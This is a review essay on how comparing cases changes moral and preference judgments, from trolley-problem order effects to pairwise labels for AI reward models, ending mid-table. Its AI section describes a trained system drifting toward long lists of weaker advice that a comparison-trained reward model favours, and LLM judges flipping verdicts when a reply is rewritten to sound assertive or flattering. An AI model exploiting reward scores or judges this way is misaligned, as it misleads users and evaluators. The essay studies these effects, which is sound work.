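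SE has its own failures here. *An illusion of unfairness in random coin flips* varied whether the participant or an opponent called heads or tails and tossed the coin. Participants who lost thought the process less fair, and liked the opponent less, when the opponent had tossed it. Participants who won thought it less fair, and felt guiltier, when they had tossed it themselves. Both people have the same chance of winning whoever tosses the coin, and a loser who thought about both versions would presumably see this and stop resenting the opponent, so her resentment, though real, isn't evidence that the toss was unfair.

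Comparison is harder to avoid when people can measure the response, as they can with a fine. An employee who is fired for an offence can fairly ask why a colleague lost only a day's pay for the same thing, and her manager can't answer without comparing the two cases.

### If experience is not what makes an act wrong

The weight of the argument from experience also depends on what one thinks morality is about. The argument is strongest under hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter and that everyone's count equally. But even a hedonist needs both modes. She should use SE to predict how each person will feel under each policy, provided they will live under only one, and then compare the totals side by side. On her view, Cooney and colleagues' allocators were mistaken if they gave up money that would have made receivers happier for the sake of a procedure the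 receivers hardly cared about.

Many people think that a life can go well or badly in ways that the person's feelings don't reflect. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, report that self-reported happiness and satisfaction are not enough to measure welfare in standard experiments on how people share with others, and that the usual alternative, inferring welfare from people's choices, gives wrong answers because preferences depend on the set of options. So happiness ratings from people who faced only one outcome leave out part of their welfare, and the choices of people who compared outcomes partly reflect which outcomes were on offer. Someone who thinks that well-being means getting what one prefers has to say which set of options reveals the real preference, and she can't work that out from the difference between JE and SE.

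If people have rights, an act can be wrong without affecting anyone's experience. Suppose a nurse secretly reads a patient's private letters, and the patient never finds out and never suffers for it. Even an accurate prediction of the patient's feelings will miss what is wrong. On this view, the better mode is whichever helps a judge notice that someone has violated a right. One case may be enough for that. A second case, in which a senior doctor reads the letters, can show whether the judge applies the right consistently. But if the second case is a billing error that cost a patient $500, the judge may compare losses and conclude that the nurse did nothing serious.

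Fairness is harder to classify, since people care about it partly because unfair treatment hurts. But they will also give up money for it when nobody has treated them unfairly. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler at Cornell, students first divided $20 with an anonymous classmate, either $10 each or $18 for themselves and $2 for the other. Next, they could split $10 equally with someone who had divided the money evenly, or split $12 equally with someone who had taken $18. Of the students who made this choice, 74% gave up a dollar to share with the fair classmate. In a different class, where nobody had taken part in the first division, 26 out of 32 did the same.

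A hedonist can reply that these students paid a dollar because they enjoyed rewarding fairness, and the experiment can't rule that out. It does show that people care how one stranger treats another, whereas Cooney and colleagues' allocators had to predict only how receivers would feel about their own treatment. The students also considered a fair and an unfair classmate together, so their choices don't show how they would have treated the unfair one alone.

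If fairness is a matter of how one person's treatment compares with another's, a judge has to compare people, but she may not need to compare cases. A single story about a manager and two employees can be enough if it includes what each employee received and how the manager decided. Which of these facts the story emphasises may affect her verdict. In a brief review of earlier research, *Children Consider Procedures, Outcomes, and Emotions When Judging the Fairness of Inequality* reports that adults are more likely to accept unequal outcomes when they think the procedure was fair, but that procedures have little effect on their judgments when the inequality stands out. People judging one case can therefore be as one-sided as people comparing two.

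Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve punishment in proportion to the gravity of what they did. Proportion requires a ranking, so retributivists need comparison, or at least a scale that somebody built by comparing. On their view, the anger of victims and jurors is at most evidence of how grave a wrong was. Someone who thinks that morality is mainly about character has more reason to study one case closely, because what an act reveals about a person depends on motives, history and whether the person regrets it. Experiments on joint and separate evaluation usually describe an act in a few sentences, and adding a second short description doesn't explain why the first person did it.

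## Can the choice of comparison case change the verdict, and should it?

Retributivists have to compare wrongs, so someone has to choose which wrongs to compare. In most experiments on joint evaluation (JE), the researcher picks a single second case. If a different second case would have produced a different verdict, it makes little sense to ask whether the JE verdict deserves trust without saying what people compared the case with.

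### Adding an option to a trolley problem

Shallow, Iliev and Medin (2011), in *Trolley problems in context*, tested this by changing the options within one dilemma. They told 168 students at Northwestern University about John, who sees a runaway trolley about to kill five people. John can push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, killing the man. He can flip a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it kills two people in some versions and four in others. He can also do nothing. Each student saw one set of options and rated every option in it on a scale from −3 (disapprove) to +3 (approve) that had no zero. The table gives the average ratings, with the share of students who approved in brackets.

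| Options John has | Students | Push (1 dies) | Switch | Do nothing (5 die) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, or nothing | 43 | −0.70 (26%) | – | 0.19 (58%) |
| Switch killing 2, or nothing | 42 | – | 1.07 (79%) | −0.40 (43%) |
| Switch killing 4, or nothing | 19 | – | 0.42 (68%) | 0.37 (63%) |
| Push, switch killing 2, or nothing | 43 | −1.33 (12%) | −0.95 (23%) | 0.23 (74%) |
| Push, switch killing 4, or nothing | 21 | −0.24 (38%) | −0.57 (38%) | −0.86 (33%) |

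Nearly four in five students approved of John diverting the trolley onto two people when his only alternative was to do nothing. When he could also push a man off a bridge, fewer than one in four approved of diverting it. These students rated every option and could have approved of all three, whereas the people in Barak-Corren and colleagues' trolley experiment could flip only one switch.

The evaluability hypothesis explains only part of this. According to the hypothesis, seeing two rescues together makes the death tolls easier to judge, so the switch should lose approval and the push, which kills fewest, should gain it. The switch did lose approval, but the push gained it only when the switch killed four, and lost it when the switch killed two.

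Shallow and colleagues think a better fit is the similarity effect, which psychologists already knew from research on shoppers. Suppose a buyer can't decide between a Toyota Prius, which uses less fuel, and a Ford Focus, which costs less. If the dealer adds a Honda that is slightly cheaper than the Prius and uses slightly more fuel, the Honda competes mainly with the Prius, and the buyer tends to prefer the Focus. In the same way, a switch that kills two resembles the push, which kills one, and makes the push less popular. A switch that kills four is closer to doing nothing, and makes doing nothing less popular. Approval of doing nothing was 74% with the first switch and 33% with the second.

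The fall in approval for the switch is large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). The evidence for the similarity effect is weaker. Students preferred pushing to doing nothing in only one group, which had 21 members. (The article's text places this reversal in a different group from the one its averages show.) The main test of whether the ranking of those two options depended on the third gave p = .026, but the researchers halved all their p-values. Without the halving it is about .05, right around the usual threshold.

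Shallow and colleagues mention a stranger result from a 2010 study by Huebner and Hauser. Fewer people chose to act when a dilemma offered two identical side tracks, with one person on each, than when it offered only one. The extra track doesn't offer a better outcome or make it easier to judge how bad one death is. Perhaps people who will divert a trolley onto the only available track dislike having to pick which of two strangers dies.

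### Changing the order

Order also affects what people compare a case with. Someone who reads about pushing a man and then about flipping a switch judges the switch with the push in mind, while someone who reads them in the opposite order judges the switch before reading about the push. If comparing the two cases led people to a settled view, they should give the same pair of verdicts in either order.

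In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which people saw cases changed their verdicts, and that it affected professional philosophers about as much as everyone else. The cases included trolley dilemmas, pairs that contrasted doing harm with allowing it, and pairs in which the same conduct turned out well or badly by luck. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they looked for conditions that would reduce the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each rated the switch case and one other trolley case, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In the other case, saving five people required pushing a man in front of a boxcar or dropping him through a trapdoor.

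The switch case averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so it went from slightly good to slightly bad. The push moved much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. The order therefore also affected how many people thought the two cases morally equivalent:

| Gave both cases the same rating | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and switch, all respondents | 24% | 45% |
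| Drop and switch, all respondents | 46% | 70% |
| Push or drop and switch, philosophers specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| Push or drop and switch, all other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The ethicists shifted most, but there were only 99 of them in this comparison, and the difference between them and other philosophers could be due to chance. No form of expertise reduced the effect. About 77% of the philosophers already knew the trolley problem, and 40% said they had held a stable opinion about it before the study, but order affected them as much as anyone. The researchers also told half the respondents to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to variants of the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These respondents took about twice as long as the others, but order affected them just as much. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*,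 a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, later research has confirmed these findings.

These results count against the idea that JE gives a considered answer to whether two cases deserve the same verdict. Comparing the push and the switch should help people decide whether the two are equivalent, but their answers depended heavily on which case they saw first.

The second case can also affect which moral principles people accept. The doctrine of double effect treats pushing and dropping alike, since each uses one man's death to save the others. Yet 60% of the non-philosophers who had seen the push accepted the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who had seen the drop. The difference among philosophers was smaller and could be chance. The evidence that order changes principles is mixed. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers supported the doctrine after one order and 46% after the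 other, but the 2015 study found no such gap.

A second case can also make people more consistent. The 2015 study included a problem about a disease that would kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone. When the first problem was worded in terms of deaths, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, but only 32% did when it was worded in terms of lives saved, although the numbers were equivalent. Those who were then given a similar problem with the opposite wording gave answers closer to an even split, so seeing both wordings made them less dependent on either.

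### Why the effect runs mostly one way

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, use the causal path from an act to its results to explain why judgments of the push change judgments of the switch much more than the reverse. When a bystander flips the switch, the trolley leaves the main track and the people on it are safe, even if the trolley breaks down before it reaches the man on the side track. People can therefore think of flipping the switch as saving some people or as killing one. When a bystander pushes a man off a bridge, his death stops the trolley, so nobody can follow the path to the rescue without passing through the killing.

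Wiegmann and Waldmann argue that people normally see the switch as a rescue, but that thinking about the push first draws their attention to the killing in the switch case. In the push case, the rescue can't be separated from the killing, so seeing the switch first has little effect on how people judge the push.

They tested this by asking people recruited online in Britain to rate whether someone should act, on a scale from 1 (certainly no) to 6 (certainly yes). In most of the dilemmas, acting saved three people and killed one.

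| Dilemma | Seen first | Seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, paired with push | 4.40 | 3.51 |
| Push, paired with switch | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| Switch to save 1,000, paired with push to save 1,000 | 4.94 | 3.66 |
| Push to save 1,000, paired with switch to save 1,000 | 3.08 | 3.37 |
| Fire, shark and gas cases where the death is a side effect | 3.87 | 3.33 |
| Fire, shark and gas cases where the death is the means | 2.60 | 2.69 |

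The last two rows come from stories without a trolley. In one, someone in a burning building can press a button that removes the oxygen, which puts out the fire but suffocates an injured man, or can use the man's body as a battering ram. The effect carried over even when the two stories had different settings, for example when a shark story preceded a fire story. A further experiment asked people to rate the act from 1 (a clear case of killing) to 6 (a clear case of saving). They rated the switch 3.95 when it came first and 3.13 when it came after the push, so they saw it more as a killing after the push.

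One rival explanation is that the push provokes an unpleasant emotion that affects how people judge whatever they read next. To test it, Wiegmann and Waldmann wrote a case in which a bystander pushes three people off the track to safety, after which the trolley runs on and kills someone further along. People rated this much better than pushing a man to his death, and neither case changed ratings of the other. If the emotion explanation were right, the fatal push should have changed ratings of the rescue. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had suggested that people want to be consistent and so follow their stronger intuition. That may be partly right, but if the stronger intuition is the one people are more confident in, the result for 1,000 lives does not fit well. Raising the number made people less sure that pushing was wrong and more sure that flipping the switch was right, yet the push still changed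 judgments of the switch, while the switch did not change judgments of the push.

The causal theory does not determine which description is better. Flipping the switch both saves people and kills someone, and seeing the push first makes the killing more prominent. This may correct a judge who had been ignoring the man on the side track, or make her forget the people on the main one. The effect may also depend on her moral views. Lombrozo (2009) found that only consequentialists, people who judge acts by their results, moderated their judgments when contrasting dilemmas appeared side by side.

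### When a rival distorts what it stands beside

The philosophical objection to comparing options is that one option can distort how a person sees the features of another. *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison* (Jian 2025) gives the example of Chad, who has to choose between his marriage and a new relationship. He cherishes the marriage when he considers it on its own. But next to the marriage, the new relationship looks endearingly quirky, so he leaves. Once the marriage is over, the contrast is gone, and the new relationship no longer seems quirky or appealing to him.

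In Jian's other example, a snob wants a car expensive enough to be a status symbol. A Jaguar doesn't seem expensive enough when he judges it alone, but it does beside a very cheap Kia, and he then strongly prefers it. The Jaguar's price hasn't changed, but the contrast has pushed his impression of it over a threshold that matters to him. Jian concludes that the snob's preference rests on a misjudgment of the Jaguar, and that he will probably regret acting on it once he stops thinking about the Kia.

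Many moral judgments involve thresholds, so the same thing could happen with them. Suppose an employer dismisses staff for serious misconduct, and a supervisor has insulted a colleague. The disciplinary panel may see the same insult, under the same rule, as serious misconduct if it has just heard about someone who came in late, and as a minor lapse if it has just heard about someone who hit a customer.

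A defender of comparison could reply that only undistorted comparisons should count. Jian answers that a rational choice is supposed to make sense from the chooser's own point of view, and Chad's choice made sense to him. Telling him what he would prefer if he saw clearly replaces his point of view with a better one. This is less of a problem for moral judgment, because a panel that wants the right verdict should be glad to replace a distorted view. But the distortion can be hard to recognise. Chad could consistently rank the new relationship above the marriage, and the marriage above living alone, so a coherence test wouldn't detect anything wrong.

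The other reply is to accept Chad's choice, because it made sense when he made it and he would still prefer the new relationship whenever he compared it with his marriage. Jian objects that a forward-looking person shouldn't have to keep thinking about a lost option to be content with the one he has. Moral judges, such as a panel that has dismissed a supervisor, often don't have to live with their verdicts as Chad lives with his choice, so regret is a weaker objection in their case. The objection that contrast produces inaccurate judgments still applies.

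Jian doesn't claim that people judging one option alone make no mistakes, and the objection doesn't cover every influence a rival option can have. A rival can also help someone see an option's hidden merits, or give the option new features, such as being the more exciting of the two.

### When a second case gives information

In *Options as Information* (2014), the psychologists Sher and McKenzie argue that a judge learns from a second option what values are normal, so a reversal between joint and separate evaluation can be a rational response to information. On this view, a student who sees both of Hsee's music dictionaries changes her estimate of how many entries such books usually have, but not necessarily what she wants from one.

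An example shows how this could produce a moral reversal. Company A spilled 400 litres of solvent into a river and reported it at once. Company B spilled 100 litres and hid it. A judge rates how badly each company behaved by scoring the size of the spill from 0 to 10, according to where it falls between the smallest and largest spills she would expect, and adding 2 points if the company hid it. If she knows nothing about spills and sees only one of these, she scores its size at 5.

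| What the judge knows | Company A (400 litres, reported) | Company B (100 litres, hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| One spill, and no idea what is usual | 5 | 7 |
| Both spills, so she assumes a range of 100 to 400 | 10 | 2 |
| Spills usually range from 0 to 1,000 litres | 4 | 3 |
| Spills usually range from 0 to 3,000 litres | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Company B looks worse when the judge sees each spill alone, and company A looks worse when she sees both. Her values and scoring rule stay the same, and each verdict is reasonable given what she knew at the time.

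But a reasonable inference can still be wrong. If spills usually range up to 1,000 litres, the comparison led her to the right ranking. If they range up to 3,000, neither spill is large, hiding a spill matters more, and her original ranking was right. The ranking changes when the upper end of the range passes 1,500 litres, and she can't learn from two spills whether it does. Her inference is also sensible only if the second case is a fair sample of spills, which it isn't if a lawyer or a researcher picked it for its contrast.

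The argument also works better for shopping than for morality. A shopper cares about the usual range partly because it tells her what else she could buy. The range of spills is only a substitute for knowing what 400 litres of solvent does to a river. A judge who knew how many fish the spill would kill wouldn't need to know how big other spills were, and 400 litres wouldn't do less damage if larger spills were common. Sher and McKenzie's account therefore fits attributes that people can't interpret, such as litres of an unfamiliar solvent, better than it fits deaths, because people know without a comparison case that two deaths are worse than one.

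### When the alternatives change the act

Sometimes an extra option should change the verdict, even for a judge who already has all the relevant information. The philosopher Joe Horton gives an example in *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017). A building is about to collapse on two children, and a passer-by can save one or both, but only by letting it crush her arms. Because the injury is so severe, it seems permissible for her to save neither. But if she is willing to suffer it, it seems wrong to save only one child when she could save both without further injury. If only one child had been in danger, saving that child would have been heroic.

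These verdicts create the puzzle in Horton's title. If saving neither child is permissible and saving only one is wrong, then someone who isn't going to save both apparently ought to save neither, even though one more child would die. Whatever the solution, the availability of the second rescue matters morally. A witness who knew only that the passer-by had lost her arms saving a child would praise her, unaware that she could have saved another child too.

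A trolley case is a simpler example of this. Shallow and colleagues describe a case Mikhail proposed in 2009, in which a switch can send the trolley onto either of two side tracks, one empty and one with a person on it. Diverting the trolley onto the person is then prohibited, although many people permit it when that is the only side track.

In both examples the agent could have chosen the extra option, whereas the second case in a JE experiment is often not something the agent could have done. A company that committed fraud didn't have the option of making a faulty safety cap instead, so a juror can't use the injured child's case to judge what the company should have done. Horton's argument therefore supports describing each case fully, including the options the agent turned down, rather than comparing separate cases. A judge can then consider the fully described case alone.

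The argument also explains less of the trolley results than it may seem to. In *Trolley problems in context*, students who saw the push as an option had a possible reason to disapprove of flipping a switch that killed two, because pushing would have killed only one. But just 12% of them approved of pushing. Most of the others presumably thought that John shouldn't push anyone, and an option he shouldn't take is a poor reason to blame him for flipping the switch. Some may have disapproved of both acts and still thought the push less bad, but it is hard to see how they could account for a fall in approval from 79% to 23%.

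### Would the effect survive full knowledge?

One way to tell whether a second case informs a judge or distorts her judgment is to ask whether it would still change her verdict if she already knew the full range of cases. A case that works by showing her what is normal should then make no difference, so if her verdict still changes, the case is doing something other than informing her.

Some effects of comparison pass this test. Students who knew the usual range of distortion ranked Hsee's CD changers the same way in joint and separate evaluation, and comparison hardly mattered for the familiar grades in Hsee and Zhang's study. In the solvent spill example, a judge who knows the usual range gives each company the same score whether she sees one or both.

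The order effects in trolley problems seem to fail this test. Schwitzgebel and Cushman came close to running it, since most of their philosophers already knew the trolley problem and half were told to consider variants before answering. Few of them can have learned anything new from the push case, yet seeing it first still changed their verdict on the switch case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman leave open whether such effects are rational in some way that psychologists haven't recognised, but if so, it isn't because the philosophers were learning what cases exist.

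The test has to hold the agent's own options fixed. A judge who knew about every rescue in history would still think it wrong to save only one of two children when both were within reach, but she would rightly change her verdict if the second child were out of reach.

She also has to have the range in mind when she judges. People who rated the damage to coral reefs already knew that humans get cancer, but most of them probably weren't thinking about it. To bring the range to mind, an experimenter could ask people to read fifty cases, from trivial to terrible, before they judge anything, and then vary which case appears beside the one being studied. Applied to punitive damages, this experiment would show how much of the nine-tenths cut in the fraud award came from learning what other wrongs look like and how much came from reading about one badly hurt child.

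## Do comparison labels teach AI systems different values from single ratings?

Developers who train AI systems on human judgments also need a comparison case, which usually comes from the system itself. A rater reads a question and two replies the system generated, then picks the better one. The record of that choice is a pairwise preference label. The second reply is whatever the system produced, so it may poorly represent the answers a person could have received.

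Developers use many such labels to train a reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score. They then use the scores to train the system or to pick the best of several replies. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, set out the usual method. If the reward model scores reply A at r_A and reply B at r_B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

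If two replies have equal scores, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's probability to 0.73, and a three-point lead raises it to 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log P(chosen reply preferred). This is 0.05 if the model gave the chosen reply a 95% chance and 3.0 if it gave it a 5% chance, so training mostly corrects confident mistakes.

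This formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score wouldn't change any prediction, so the labels can't show whether both replies were good or both were terrible. They also don't show how much better a rater thought the winner was. If 93% of raters choose A, the formula puts A 2.6 points ahead, whether they thought A was far better or could hardly tell the replies apart.

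Alternatively, each rater can see one reply and score it, for instance from 1 to 7. Bansal and colleagues rescale these ratings to run from 0 to 1 and train the reward model to predict them, using squared error as the penalty. Ratings do record whether a reply is good, but raters may use the scale differently, much as juries differ in how they turn outrage into dollar awards.

Whether it was trained on comparisons or single ratings, a reward model scores one reply at a time, and the user usually sees one reply. A reward model trained on comparisons will weigh the qualities of a reply as raters did in joint evaluation (JE), although people will read the reply in separate evaluation (SE).

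### Two replies about reporting a colleague

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether to report a colleague who has been padding his expenses. The numbers here are invented. Reply A lists many considerations, and scores 9 out of 10 for how many it covers but 5 for the soundness of its advice. Reply B scores 4 and 8. A rater who sees both replies notices at once that one list is longer, and gives 70% of the weight to the number of considerations and 30% to soundness. A rater who sees only one reply has no second list to compare it with, and gives 20% of the weight to the number of considerations and 80% to soundness.

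| | Score of A | Score of B | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights when comparing (0.7 and 0.3) | 7.8 | 5.2 | 0.93 |
| Weights when reading one reply (0.2 and 0.8) | 5.8 | 7.2 | 0.20 |

A reward model trained on comparisons would favour A, while one trained on single readings would favour B, with a probability of 0.80. The ranking flips when the weight on the number of considerations exceeds 0.375.

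The effect could grow during training, because the system learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. Suppose it can make its lists longer by adding weaker advice. With the comparison weights, gaining a point for number raises the reward as long as soundness falls by less than about 2.3 points (0.7 divided by 0.3), while with the single-view weights soundness can fall by only a quarter of a point. The system trained on comparisons would probably drift towards long lists of poor advice.

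The example assumes that soundness is the easier attribute to judge alone, but the opposite is just as plausible. A rater who reads only A may not realise the advice is bad. If B points out that the colleague may have had permission to claim the money, a rater who sees both may notice that A ignored an obvious possibility. Comparison would then give soundness more weight. Hsee's evaluability hypothesis predicts that whichever attribute is harder to judge alone will count for more in a comparison, but it doesn't determine which attribute of moral advice that is.

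The purpose of the label also matters. If the aim is to satisfy the user, the rater who prefers the longer list may be showing distinction bias. But the advice also affects the colleague, and if B leaves out a fact that would have cleared him, a user who reads only B won't know it is missing.

### One outcome at a time, or forty together

In the most direct test of evaluation modes in AI systems so far, Marks and Vollberg (2026, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*) asked language models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). In the separate condition, each outcome had its own prompt. In the joint condition, one prompt listed all 40 outcomes. In a third condition, the model rated the outcomes one by one with its earlier ratings in view. Two models, gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, completed all three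 conditions.

The researchers fitted curves in which the rating is proportional to the amount raised to a power, ρ. If ρ is 1, a sum ten times as large gets a rating ten times as high. If ρ is close to 0, all gains get about the same rating. The last column of the table shows what each range of ρ implies.

| Condition | ρ | Rating of £10 relative to £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each outcome alone | 0.16 to 0.20 | 1.4 to 1.6 times |
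| One by one, earlier ratings in view | 0.34 to 0.56 | 2.2 to 3.6 times |
| All outcomes together | 0.87 to 0.98 | 7.4 to 9.5 times |

These are close to the two curves that Hsee and Zhang drew for people. The middle row also matters for collecting labels, because a rater may score a hundred replies one after another.

A joint prompt changes the format as well as the context. The model has to return a numbered list, and it may spread its numbers out for that reason alone. The one-by-one condition kept the original format and still straightened the curve, which suggests that comparison causes at least part of the straightening. A second study, which framed the outcomes as stock price moves, found the same pattern.

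The evaluation mode also affected which values the models appeared to hold. When they rated outcomes alone, eight of nine models rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put wins of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale and losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. This asymmetry largely disappeared when the models chose between gambles and sure amounts. The ratings are only what the models report when asked, and Marks and Vollberg don't claim that the models feel anything.

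The experiment can't show a JE/SE reversal, because the outcomes differ only in the sum won or lost. It also tested only monetary outcomes, and only two models in the joint condition. It does show that evaluation mode can change how strongly a language model's ratings respond to the size of a gain or loss, which matters if developers use language models as raters.

### Moral options alone, in pairs and all at once

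*From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing moral judgment, although it was not designed to test evaluation modes. It used 1,079 dilemmas written by GPT-4o. Each offers six possible actions, one for each concern in Moral Foundations Theory, which traces most moral judgments to care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In one dilemma, a manager at a software company discovers a flaw that could expose users' personal data. The care option is to tell the users at once and help them secure their data, the fairness option is to publish a report and plan compensation, and the sanctity option is to halt all other projects until the software is clean.

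The researchers gave each dilemma to a range of language models in four ways. A model either saw one action and decided whether to take it, or chose between two, three or all six. The table shows how often GPT-4o took each kind of action when it saw only that action, and how often it picked that kind from all six.

| Concern | Accepted when seen alone | Chosen from all six |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 91% | 29% |
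| Sanctity | 83% | 7% |
| Liberty | 77% | 18% |
| Authority | 76% | 9% |
| Fairness | 68% | 33% |
| Loyalty | 44% | 4% |

Fairness moves from fifth place to first, and sanctity from second to fifth. When GPT-4o had to choose between only fairness and sanctity, it chose fairness 62% of the time. Six of the nine models with full results accepted sanctity more often than fairness when shown one action, but chose fairness more often from the set of six. The other three were all Claude models. Llama-3-70b also reversed its ranking of care and authority. It accepted care more often when shown one action (93% against 70%), but chose authority more often from the set of six (37% against 31%).

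Jotautaitė and colleagues conclude that the models' moral preferences are not robust. However, the two tasks measure different things, so the results don't establish a reversal between joint and separate evaluation, although they look like one. A model that sees one action decides whether it is acceptable, while a model that sees several decides which is best. Halting other projects to fix a security flaw is hard to object to, but it is seldom the most useful thing to do for people whose data are at risk. A judge could consistently accept nearly every sanctity option and still nearly always prefer something else. To test for a reversal, the researchers would have had to ask how good each action was, on the same scale, in both modes.

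The yes-or-no format raises another doubt. Huang (2026) argues in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* that such biases on moral dilemmas are not shifts in moral judgment. A general tendency to answer yes would raise all six concerns, so it wouldn't put sanctity above fairness, but a tendency that depended on wording might. GPT-4o also graded the dilemmas it had written, and the researchers found sanctity harder to represent well than care or fairness. The models are several generations old.

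The evidence of reversals in people's moral judgments is better. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) compared directly killing one person to save many with indirectly killing one person to save a few. Participants rated the direct killing as morally worse in SE and the indirect killing as morally worse in JE. This happened whether the same people or different people took part in the two modes. The result resembles that of the trolley experiment by Barak-Corren and colleagues, but participants in that experiment chose which switch to flip instead of judging how moral the actions were.

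Landy and colleagues also found differences between kinds of comparison. In a matching task, people fill in a missing number, such as how many lives one act must save to be as good as another. People favored direct killing more often when matching than when choosing between the acts or rating them. Susceptibility to these reversals correlated with Faith in Intuition, a measure of how much people trust their gut feelings. The verdicts in a dataset may therefore depend on who the raters are as well as on what they see.

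If a developer collected labels on these dilemmas, single ratings would push a reward model to score the indirect killing higher, and pairwise labels would push it the other way. This inference rests on six experiments with 719 participants, using dilemmas that researchers chose for the purpose. A real dataset would contain thousands of cases, most without such a sharp conflict between the number of lives and the way someone dies. No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 collects moral labels from people in both modes, trains a reward model on each set and compares the verdicts. It is therefore unknown whether the reversals that Landy and colleagues found would carry over to an AI system.

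### Scales and forced pairs in moral tests

Tests of language models' moral values use both joint and separate evaluation. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), models rated single acts, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play, from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), models gave a verdict and a one-paragraph explanation on one scenario at a time from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

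Other researchers prefer forced pairs, in which the model has to pick one of two options. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), one reason is that models struggle to use a rating scale consistently, while a choice between two options requires no shared scale. Researchers can then turn the choices into scores, often with Elo, the chess ranking system, which uses the same kind of formula as a reward model.

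Scores from comparisons of single acts don't perfectly predict judgments of people, even when those judgments also come from comparisons. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) tested whether the Elo scores of single acts predict how ten recent models judge a person who has done two of them. Adding the two scores explained 73% of the variation in these judgments. Some of the remaining variation was systematic, because an extreme act counted for more than its own score predicted.

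Forcing a choice between two options can also record a preference where a model has little or none. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 language models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy in the abstract, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, between 48% and 100% of the answers were neutral. The paper also ranked each model's values by its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas with two options. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation between the abstract ranking and the dilemma ranking was about 0.2 when both tasks forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers to the abstract questions, because only its firmer preferences then counted. When the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, many made so few choices that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

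Weak preferences do little harm to a reward model if raters who don't care pick at random, since the labels will split evenly and the two responses will get similar scores. They do more harm if some trivial feature tips most raters the same way, because the formula would treat that agreement as a large difference in quality.

### Judges distracted by style

Language models that act as raters seem to be swayed more by style when they compare replies than when they score them singly. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had four open models judge replies to everyday requests, either by choosing between two or by scoring each from 1 to 7. Another model then rewrote the losing reply to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged, and the judges evaluated the replies again. Their preference flipped in about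 35% of cases when they chose between replies and 9% when they scored each one.

A second experiment suggests that single scoring doesn't flip less often merely because it gives nearly every reply the same score. The researchers used requests with formatting rules, such as a required number of paragraphs, so that a program could check which replies followed them. When one reply broke the rules, judges in both modes generally identified the better one. After the researchers made the faulty reply more assertive, pairwise judging became much less accurate, unless the reply broke every rule, while single scoring stayed about as accurate.

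When both replies followed all the rules, their single scores were equal in 85% to 93% of cases. Judges who compared the same replies declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the instructions allowed ties. They apparently looked for a difference and found one in the style.

Replacing one reply can also change how a judge ranks the others. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama models rank three replies to the same request, then replaced one of the replies. The order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and the position of the new reply.

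Comparing replies works better than scoring each alone, unless one reply is designed to mislead. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) measured how often language models agreed with human preferences. On ordinary replies, GPT-4o agreed 69% of the time when it compared two replies and 52% when it scored each alone. Single scoring did better on 319 pairs in which one reply looked good but didn't do what the user had asked. GPT-4o was right in 88% of these pairs when it scored replies alone and in at most 86% when it compared them. The weaker GPT-3.5 was right in 52% when it scored replies alone and in less than 40% when it compared them.

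Jeong and colleagues then read a model's explanations for 100 wrong comparisons. In 64 of them, the model had correctly described what was wrong with the worse reply but picked it anyway. So the model often noticed the flaw when comparing replies but gave it too little weight. When the researchers had the model assess each reply separately before comparing them, it did better on the misleading pairs and about as well on the ordinary ones.

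Neither study asked moral questions. This matters because tone can be part of the quality of moral advice, while it has nothing to do with whether a reply contains three paragraphs. For example, a reply that confidently tells someone to report a colleague on weak evidence is worse than one that admits doubt. A comparison that draws attention to tone could help a judge who dislikes false confidence and mislead one who is impressed by it.

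### Do people's ratings and rankings agree?

Bansal and colleagues asked human raters to score replies from 1 to 7 and to choose between pairs of the same replies. They turned the ratings into preferences by treating the reply with the higher score as the winner, then compared these with the direct choices. The two methods disagreed on 59% of 500 human comparisons and on 58% of the 42,000 pairs that GPT-3.5 judged. These figures overstate the problem because they count a tie in one method and a narrow win in the other as a disagreement.

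| Human raters, 500 comparisons | Share |
|---|---|
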